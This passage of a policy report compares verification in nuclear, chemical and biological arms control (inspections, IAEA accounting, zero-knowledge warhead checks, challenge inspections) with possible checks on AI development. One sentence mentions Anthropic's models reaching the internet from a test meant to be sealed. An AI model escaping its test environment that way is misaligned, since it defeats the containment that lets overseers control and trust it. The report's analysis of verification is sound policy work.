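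Vaynman's main test is *demonstrable control*, meaning whether the host state can limit what a tool collects and confirm that the limit is working. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking around or remembering what they saw. A camera is easier to control because the host can fix its angle and resolution. The inspecting state may also have to explain how its tool works to show that the limits are real, which would give away its own secrets, so an old and well-understood device can be more acceptable than a better one.

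AI does badly on this test as a monitoring tool. It can improve outside monitoring by searching satellite images much faster than people can. But it can also combine pieces of data that seem harmless separately, and the host cannot know in advance which pieces will matter. A state that showed its rival the algorithm as reassurance might reveal how its other military systems work. Vaynman also expected AI to help states cheat, for example by producing fake images, and concluded that on balance AI would make agreements less likely.

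This was Vaynman's forecast, based partly on how easy it was to fool image-recognition systems at the time. Better AI may fix some of those errors, but it would also extract more information from the same data, so the host's main worry would remain. Vaynman proposes that rivals build a monitoring tool together from the start, so that both know what it can do.

### How doubt leads to demands for more access

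Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that these problems reinforce each other in AI. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing, and a joint body would check records of how their chips were used. A state that fears what its rival might infer from the records will hand over fewer. The rival then becomes less sure that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to call for a stricter standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the first state more afraid. Better AI analysis can detect more cheating, but it also lets the rival infer more from every record.

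Iraq and the United States went through much of this cycle without AI. Each Iraqi refusal made the United States more suspicious, and the demands that followed made Saddam's fears worse.

The cycle can stop if both sides settle for a level of access that is good enough. In the middle row of the first table, any detection rate from 37% to 66% would work, so A could accept 40%. But if A's parliament insisted on 70%, the deal would fail even though neither the technology nor B's behaviour had changed. Daley therefore treats the standard of proof as a political choice that technical evidence can only narrow. He proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test claims about possible ways to cheat, so that opponents cannot raise a new claim whenever agreement is near.

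His other remedy is *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the fact of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. In the model, a filter reduces how much each inspection exposes. If it halved the shift in value for each extra 10 points of detection, from 0.2 to 0.1, a previously impossible deal would become possible, provided the filter still let enough evidence through. A needs 37% detection, so the deal would still fail if the filter held detection down to 35%.

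How well a filter works depends on the rule. Suppose two states agree never to exceed a cap on training runs, and the joint body tells each of them once a month only whether the other has complied. As long as both obey, the answer is always yes, and many such answers reveal little more than one. But under the agreement Daley imagines, the declarations change whenever a large run begins, because the agreement is meant to give that warning. After a few years, the declarations would also show how often the other state trains a large model, and perhaps whether it was speeding up. No filter can remove this information, because it follows from the facts the states agreed to exchange.

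The inspected state also has to trust the filter. Cryptographic methods may help it do so, but Daley concedes that nobody has shown filtering would work against a hostile state. The work he cites measured and reduced leaks in only six limited tasks. A filter also cannot control what spies learn elsewhere and combine with the official answers.

### Companies and safety practices

Coe and Vaynman's model is about weapons, and some of it does not apply to companies. A rival company can take customers and copy methods, but it cannot invade. If an auditor leaks a company's secrets, the company can sue, whereas Iraq had no court where it could sue the CIA. Companies should therefore be able to allow more access than hostile states can, as American nuclear utilities do when they let one another's staff inspect their plants. This advantage shrinks if a foreign government is likely to break into the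 auditor's files.

Obeying a safety rule is also often much easier to prove than being unarmed. Many safety rules require a developer to do something, such as run a test, and the developer can show a record of having done it, whereas a state would have to prove that it has no hidden weapons. A developer that skips one test also seldom gains a decisive advantage. If W − V were 1 instead of 2.5 in the first example, cheating would gain B only 0.13, while the left side would be at least 0.18, so the deal would hold without monitoring.

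That result depends on the model's assumption that A always finds out when B has succeeded in arming, which suits weapons better than tests. A developer that saved a month by skipping a test would have no reason to tell anyone, and its rivals might never notice. If they could not detect the skipped test, nothing would deter the developer from skipping it.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that A never mistakes compliance for cheating. They say occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because A might punish a state that had complied. AI incidents could easily cause such errors. When Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed, a rival watching only the network traffic could not have told the accident from a deliberate breach. To clear itself, Anthropic might have had to disclose its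 test logs and its dealings with Irregular, and so reveal much more than the rule required.

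## What nuclear arms treaties reveal and what they hide

Despite this trade-off, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their most dangerous weapons. In their first agreements, each side relied on what it could observe from outside. From 1987 they also admitted inspectors to missile bases, under rules that restricted what the inspectors could see. The table lists the main agreements, starting with those that revealed least.

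| Agreement | Main evidence of compliance | What the parties could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban (1963) | Each side's own sensors | Most details of underground tests |
| SALT I (1972) | Satellites and other outside monitoring | The number of warheads on a missile |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Declarations, inspections and monitors at a factory gate | Warhead design and work inside the factory |
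| START I (1991) | The same, plus data from missile tests | Warhead design |
| New START (2010) | Declarations, notifications and warhead counts on chosen missiles | Warhead design and the number of warheads in storage |

### Agreements checked from outside

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, for example by finding radioactive particles in the air. Underground tests were harder to detect, because a small one could look like an earthquake on the seismometers of the time. American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, would accept no more than three. The parties never settled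 this dispute, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and continued them for decades.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no clear violation of the test ban. The main possible exception is a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979, which may have been a secret test by a treaty member. The parties could check compliance without telling each other anything, but the ban did little to slow the development of new weapons.

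The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972, known together as SALT I. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers, and the other restricted missile defences. According to Baker, the Soviet Union again rejected inspections for fear of spying. Each side therefore relied on its *national technical means*, the treaty term for satellites, radar and other outside monitoring. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. The United States also led in missiles with several warheads and did not want to give up that lead. In the following years, both countries added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement.

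Even outside monitoring needed some cooperation. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to deliberately hide weapons from them. Such rules forbid jamming a satellite, for instance, or putting nets over mobile missiles. Baker notes that Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, recalled this promise as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement in those talks.

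### The quarrel over missile test data

A missile on a test flight radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use to engineers on the ground. Foreign listening stations can pick up these signals, called *telemetry*, and analysts can use them to work out how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed each side only one new type of land-based long-range missile. It counted an old missile as new if certain features, such as its length or the weight it could carry, changed by more than 5%. Telemetry was some of the best evidence of such changes.

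SALT II let each side encrypt its telemetry unless the encryption impeded verification, but did not list the data that verification required. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Proving this would have required American officials to name the data they were missing, which would have revealed the signals they could normally intercept and understand. The US Senate never approved the treaty, and the two governments did not resolve the dispute under it.

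START I solved the problem in 1991 with a rule that left less room for argument. Each side had to give the other full access to its telemetry. According to Baker, the treaty banned four ways of denying access: encrypting the signals, jamming foreign receivers, broadcasting in a narrow beam, and storing the data in a capsule that falls to the ground. Each side could still encrypt or encapsulate its data on 11 occasions a year. Under this rule, a party could object to an encrypted test without explaining what it had hoped to learn from it.

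### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the summer of 1991, the two countries had destroyed about 2,700 of these missiles, according to an opinion piece in The Moscow Times. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit because finding a single banned missile is enough to prove a violation, without a count of the rest.

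Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspection Team Composition and Equipment* describes their methods as mostly "low" technology. Ten inspectors visited a defined site, looked around and measured length, diameter and weight. Each country also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile factories. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* recounts that thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. An American team did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals, using X-ray equipment. Neither team could enter the factory, so each could check what came out without learning how the other side made its missiles.

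The SS-25, a Soviet missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres, was legal, but it travelled in a sealed canister that could have concealed a banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that, after considerable discussion, the Soviet Union let inspectors measure the neutrons coming from the canister. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 carried three, which give a different reading, so the inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening the canister. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, this was the only check in the treaty that involved the nuclear parts of the weapons.

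In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a new missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied that the missile could fly far enough to be banned, and said in December 2018 that it would not let American inspectors see it, according to The Moscow Times (2018). The treaty's inspection rights had expired in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, since it detected the missile. But the United States still had to persuade others with evidence from its own intelligence agencies, and Russia had no duty to help settle the matter.

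### Twelve years of data and three without

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to TASS's *FACTBOX*. The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, such as a missile leaving a base for repair. The inspection annex, published by NTI, gave inspectors the right to read the unique identifier on every missile and bomber, so moving one missile between two bases to deceive them would have been risky.

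Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile, and the host showed them its front end with the objects on it covered. The inspectors counted the objects but did not see their shape. If the host declared that an object was not a warhead, the inspectors could hold a neutron detector to it. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had just used an improved detector in Russia for the first time. By the US State Department's count, the parties had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by February 2023.

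By then, inspections had stopped. The parties paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. It argued that flight bans and visa problems after its invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States, which gave the Americans an unfair advantage. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but did not withdraw from the treaty. Daily Sabah's *Nuclear treaty's expiry signals shift for world powers* (2026) describes what remained as a commitment to stay under the agreed limits.

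This period comes close to a test of an arms limit without shared information. In January 2025 the State Department reported that it could not tell whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024, and that Russia might at times have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites would probably have revealed dozens of new silos or a new submarine, but they could not show whether a missile that used to carry three warheads now carried four. The United States also had 12 years of Russian declarations to compare with its satellite images, though these declarations became less useful as they aged.

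New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a nuclear arms treaty for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to keep only the treaty's caps on numbers for another year. President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up (The Moscow Times, *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

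Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Trump wants China to join the next treaty. China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and has long insisted that they make deep cuts first.

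### Keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost all other countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. They may run nuclear power plants, but they must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The IAEA keeps the detailed accounts confidential and reports its conclusions, so it works as a trusted third party.

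The comparison works like a stocktake. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.8 kg, the difference may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. If they measure 97 kg, the plant is missing 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Critics quoted by Baker think a bomb would take much less.

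A cheat could also take a little from many cans. If he removed 100 grams from each of 80 cans in a store of 400, inspectors might miss the loss in a quick weighing. But if they measured 11 random cans precisely, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of the 80. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95%.

Even false declarations help, because they give inspectors specific claims to check. In 1992 the IAEA's first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The deliveries stopped after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor.

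This system was meant to check declared sites, and Iraq exploited that limit. In 1991, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret work on enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of it had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly to check declared material. The accounts for that material had contained no sign of the secret programme.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that sign it must tell the IAEA about more places, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors may visit many of these sites with a day's notice, and they may ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. Wiping a surface with a cloth can pick up particles of uranium. The IAEA still needs to know where to look, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for this. The agencies can point to a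 suspicious building, but few governments would believe them without an independent inspection.

Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under full IAEA safeguards. Without the newer Additional Protocol, those safeguards missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. No state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while under an Additional Protocol, which may mean that the protocol deters cheating or that few have tried. Even with the protocol, the IAEA often cannot reach a firm conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

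### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Past treaties counted warheads by the missiles that carried them. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage, or required their destruction, would need a way to tell a real warhead from a fake. The owner cannot let an inspector examine a warhead freely, because that would reveal its design.

One solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead but shows the inspector only a green or a red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* describes two versions. The first checks agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002. The weakness of this version is that the owner knows exactly how much material it can remove before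 the light turns red. The second compares the object with a template, a recorded measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real.

With either version, both sides have to trust the electronics. The owner fears that the device may leak the secret measurement, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show green. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret measurement, so nobody has to hide it. The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

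Their method uses a beam of neutrons. Some pass through the warhead and reach detectors behind it, and the pattern they form would reveal the design. Suppose one detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a real warhead lets 300 of them through, a number only its owner knows.

1. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads two detectors with 700 counts each.
2. The inspector decides at random which detector to place behind a reference warhead and which behind the object to be tested.
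3. Both objects receive the same dose of neutrons. If both are real, each detector gains 300 counts and ends at 1,000.
4. The inspector reads the totals. They are what an empty beam would have produced, so the inspector learns that the objects match but not that the secret number is 300.

Now suppose the tested object is a fake that lets 450 neutrons through. The owner could try to hide this by loading one detector with 550 counts instead of 700. The table shows the possible totals.

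| | Detector loaded with 700 | Detector loaded with 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Real warhead | 1,000 | 850 |
| Fake | 1,150 | 1,000 |

The trick works only if the inspector happens to put the second detector behind the fake. The chance of this happening every time is 1/2 for one round, 1/32 for five and less than 1 in 1,000 for ten. If the trick fails, the odd totals also reveal something about the warhead, so an owner who cheats risks exposing the secret as well as losing the deal.

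The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a total of 1,150 would be suspicious. But if the owner loaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 neutrons from the beam would vary, by about 17. After many measurements, an inspector could work out the secret number from that smaller variation. The owner has to load the detectors with a neutron beam too, so that the 700 varies in the same way.

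*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a laboratory test of this, with aluminium and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The seven detectors needed no electronics because they contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The method confirmed when an arrangement of cubes matched the reference, and could detect arrangements that differed significantly. The team used only one angle and one neutron energy, and a real inspection would need several.

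*Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, raises practical objections. The method shows only that objects are alike, so a host could present identical empty containers. At least one reference warhead must therefore be genuine, perhaps one that inspectors took from a missile on active duty, and inspectors must be able to track it from then on. Each measurement could take up to several hours, which limits how often inspectors can repeat it. An honest host could also reveal secrets if a warhead is slightly misplaced or the beam is unsteady, because any total other than the expected one reveals part of the pattern. The method reduces how much each side has to trust the other, but both would still have to trust the history of the reference warhead.

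### Who decides whether verification is adequate

No verification system catches every violation. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. The standard is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which violations are significant and how much risk is tolerable.

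The 1963 dispute shows that deciding how much inspection is enough takes political judgment as well as technical calculation. Suppose seismometers record 20 suspicious tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test. If inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have a 15% chance of finding the test and seven have a 35% chance. If there are four tests, the chance of finding at least one is 51% with three inspections and 85% with seven. A seismologist could calculate these figures, but not whether a 51% chance of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or whether a few undetected tests would matter more than continued testing by everyone. Those judgments depended on what people thought of the Soviet Union and of the test ban.

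Nancy Gallagher makes this argument in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of the test-ban negotiations. Americans who wanted a ban tended to find modest checks sufficient, while those who distrusted any deal with Moscow could always ask for more. Both groups argued in technical terms, so their disagreement seemed to be about seismometers, but better seismometers could not resolve it.

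Politics can also lead to more inspection than a treaty needs. A 1988 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, argued that the INF Treaty relied heavily on inspectors because President Reagan had told the public for years that earlier treaties were unverifiable, so a new one had to look different. It also argued that inspections were oversold. Their later record is better than this suggests, but catching cheats was not the only reason the treaty included so many.

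In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, the access inspectors get and whether a host can refuse them. START I scored highest with 59, followed by New START with 57 and the INF Treaty with 54. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the politics of the negotiations. The top three were all between two countries of similar strength that could each demand the same of the other. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the result fits Gallagher's history.

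### What carries over to AI

Baker draws cautiously optimistic lessons for AI, though only for rules on training models with thousands of specialised chips. States might have to disclose where their data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear missiles. Companies might worry about inspectors coming close to secret software, but governments accepted inspectors close to secret weapons. Baker concludes that the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided that engineers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments first set up a limited inspection system that they can expand later.

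The second recommendation rests on a pattern in the nuclear record. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole countries, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. This order does not prove that the earlier inspections made the later ones possible. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved greatly in the late 1980s, which could explain both the INF Treaty and START I. The stronger system for whole countries also came only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and AI negotiators may not get such a clear warning in time. Baker also admits that governments will probably be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they consider AI less urgent.

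Nuclear treaties are also a poor guide to sharing some of the information that AI developers need. Under the treaties, each side disclosed how many weapons it had and where, which helped assure the other that it was complying. Neither side had to explain how its weapons had malfunctioned. The treaties therefore show that rivals can exchange evidence of compliance under strict limits, but they provide little evidence of whether rivals would teach each other how to avoid accidents.

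Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that treaty inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check, such as neutron readings from an SS-25 canister. No comparable instrument shows in advance whether an AI model will behave dangerously. Private companies lead AI development, and a model may be out of date before diplomats finish negotiating about it. New START took about a year to negotiate, but the missiles it limited stayed in service for decades.

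The greatest difference between missiles and AI models is that models can be copied. When inspectors watched a crew destroy an SS-20, the Soviet Union had one missile fewer, but if they watched a company erase a dangerous model, a copy might survive elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and unlike uranium it leaves no particles for an inspector to find. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore suggest restricting things that are easier to check, such as the size and weight of an armed drone or the computing hardware that AI needs. Inspectors can count chips as they count missiles, and whoever held a secret copy of a model would still need many chips to run it on a large scale.

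## Disclosure under the rules on chemical weapons, biological weapons and outbreaks

Chemical and biological weapons are harder than missiles to distinguish from civilian products. A pesticide plant may also be able to make nerve agents, and Daley notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon, but only the chemical ban has inspectors. Comparing the two bans gives some idea of what a safety protocol loses when its parties tell each other very little.

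### An inspection of a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. By July 2023, member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes in all.

The treaty also covers private industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. According to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy ministry, Britain must declare the relevant plants every year, and OPCW inspectors then check some declarations on site.

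Suppose a British company makes a Schedule 2 chemical that is used in ink but could also be used to make mustard gas. It declares that it made 50 tonnes last year, above the 10-tonne threshold for inspections. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice, and its team may stay for up to four days. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the government's authorisation names every inspector. The table shows how the team can inspect the site without learning the company's trade secrets.

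| Question | What the inspectors may check | What the company may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plant make about 50 tonnes? | Stocks, and production and shipping records for this chemical | Prices, profits and records of unrelated products |
| Could it be making something else? | The outside of the reaction vessels, the pipes, the controls and the waste treatment | Details of the process that the question does not require |
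| Is a banned chemical present? | A sample, normally analysed on site | The full composition of the sample |

If the records show that the company bought enough raw material for 70 tonnes, the inspectors can ask what happened to the rest. The company might show them batch records of a faulty production run. The software can compare the sample's test result with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and display only the matches. The inspectors learn that the sample contains no nerve agent, but not what else is in the ink. This resembles the information barrier that engineers designed for nuclear warheads.

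A confidentiality annex governs what happens to the information afterwards. OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The director-general can punish staff who leak information and lift their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks, so a company that loses a valuable secret may get no compensation.

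### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a member suspects secret work elsewhere, it can ask for a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls this right a key element of the treaty's verification system. The suspected state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

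Part X of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes online, sets out the procedure. The host country must let specially designated inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may then use *managed access* to withhold sensitive items while still addressing the question of compliance. It may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to prove in some other way that what it has hidden does not violate the treaty.

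The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. If four of a building's 40 rooms contain banned work and the inspectors choose ten, they have a 70% chance of entering at least one of the four. The host keeps most of its building private but cannot predict which rooms it will have to open. However, it has more than four days to clean up, which is long enough to remove documents, though chemical traces are harder to remove.

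No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls the idea "uncharted territory". Syria joined the convention in 2013. In April 2018, a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, killing about 43 people. The OPCW sent investigators, but no government requested a challenge inspection of a Syrian weapons site. A government that makes such a request is openly accusing another and may have to reveal its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the request also helps to clear the suspect.

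Syria had declared 26 sites. After its government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said it had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons work. As with the IAEA in Iraq, thorough checks of declared sites had not shown that the declaration was complete.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It has 189 parties but no organisation to enforce it, according to a UN background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). The unit has four staff, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each have a veto.

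One of those five, the Soviet Union, broke the treaty it had helped to write. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, and used it to hide much of a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

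Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak. An American-led team then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Outsiders could establish the cause once they had access to the city, but that was more than a decade after the outbreak.

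The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials did not believe it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. Alibek emigrated to the United States the next year and had reasons to please his hosts, so readers should treat his account with some caution. If it is accurate, the lack of inspections helped the Soviet Union hide its weapons and helped its officials justify them.

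### Why the verification protocol failed

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the final draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories. Inspectors would have visited some of them and investigated accusations of violations. By the morning of 25 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the draft as the basis for a deal, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* by Pearson, Dando and Sims.

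The United States then rejected the draft protocol. Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the draft would not help verify compliance and would put national security and business secrets at risk. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would not accept the text "even with changes".

The objection about trade secrets had an obvious answer, since chemical companies already accepted inspectors and the draft let hosts limit access. But a biotechnology company may have more to lose, because its most valuable secret may be a microbe, and anyone who takes a few living cells can grow more. This makes a microbe more like an AI model than like a chemical product such as ink, since a sample of ink can't produce more ink.

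American officials also wanted to protect *biodefence*, the research that prepares a country for biological attacks, because inspectors might learn which attacks the United States could not stop. Later in 2001, news reports revealed that the United States had secretly built a model of a biological bomb and a plant able to produce biological agents, and planned to make a more potent form of anthrax to test its vaccine. An article published by the Arms Control Association argued that hiding such work from inspectors "only breeds suspicion". The projects may have been purely defensive, but from outside they looked much like a weapons programme, so other countries had good reason to want to see them.

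The dispute about detection depends partly on what inspections are for. Suppose states declare 1,000 sites, one of which secretly makes weapons. Inspectors visit 200 sites a year at random and have a 50% chance of recognising the weapons work if they visit the guilty site. Their chance of finding it is 10% in any year and 65% over ten years. Supporters of the protocol wanted a government that was thinking of cheating to doubt that it would escape detection, but they did not expect inspectors to catch every violation.

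If the inspectors also wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent sites they visit, they raise about four false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 40 is genuine. A careful cheat could also use an unlisted site. The American position was therefore more consistent than it sounds, because inspections can be too weak to expose a government that hides its weapons and still reveal the secrets of one that cooperates. Nearly all the other negotiators still thought the draft worth adopting.

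Besides the problem of secrecy, the talks suffered from disputes about export controls, as Daley notes. Some states wanted fewer limits on the biological equipment they could buy, while the United States feared that the protocol would weaken those limits. The negotiations ended after the United States rejected any legally binding protocol, which shocked many delegations, according to the Acronym Institute. Given the disputes about export controls, a deal might have failed even without the American rejection.

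### Voluntary reports and the current talks

Since 1987 the parties have exchanged some information through annual *confidence-building reports*, which cover matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine factories and past weapons work. The parties agreed to file these reports every year, but they are not legally required to. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, found low participation, doubts about accuracy, restricted access to many reports and little analysis of them. Until 2021, no more than half of the parties had reported in any one year.

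Participation has since improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024, or about 60% of the parties. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, parties had submitted 108 reports for 2025 by 12 September of that year.

More reports do not necessarily bring more assurance. CBW Events notes broad agreement that the reports contain too little detail to judge compliance. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while running a weapons programme. The reports may still be useful domestically, because a government must find out which dangerous laboratories it has before it can list them.

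In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recommends, among many other things, setting up another group to develop verification measures. That group would consider mandatory declarations, site visits and investigations of accusations, while protecting national security and trade secrets. The draft returns to much of what the parties discussed in the 1990s.

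By the end of August 2026, negotiators in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group had provisionally agreed on about 93.5% of their text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They still disagreed about whether verification might be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned. President Trump had told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. Iran and Russia had also raised objections in recent sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export controls were still deeply contested.

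The working group has five days of meetings left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and needs consensus. The parties could not even agree on rules of procedure for their annual meeting in 2025, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). If the working group succeeds, its recommendations go to a conference in 2027. Under the 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the following conference, due in 2032, so inspections are many years away at best.

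### What the biological ban has achieved

CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared, which it calls an "underlying success". No government today openly claims a right to have them. A state that wants them has to hide the work from its own scientists and neighbours, and hiding it makes the work slower and more expensive.

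A weapon's usefulness may affect whether states obey a ban more than the quality of the checks does. Biological weapons act slowly and can infect the side that uses them, which is why many armies had little interest in them. Chemical weapons are easier to use on a battlefield, and Syria used them repeatedly after joining a treaty with inspectors.

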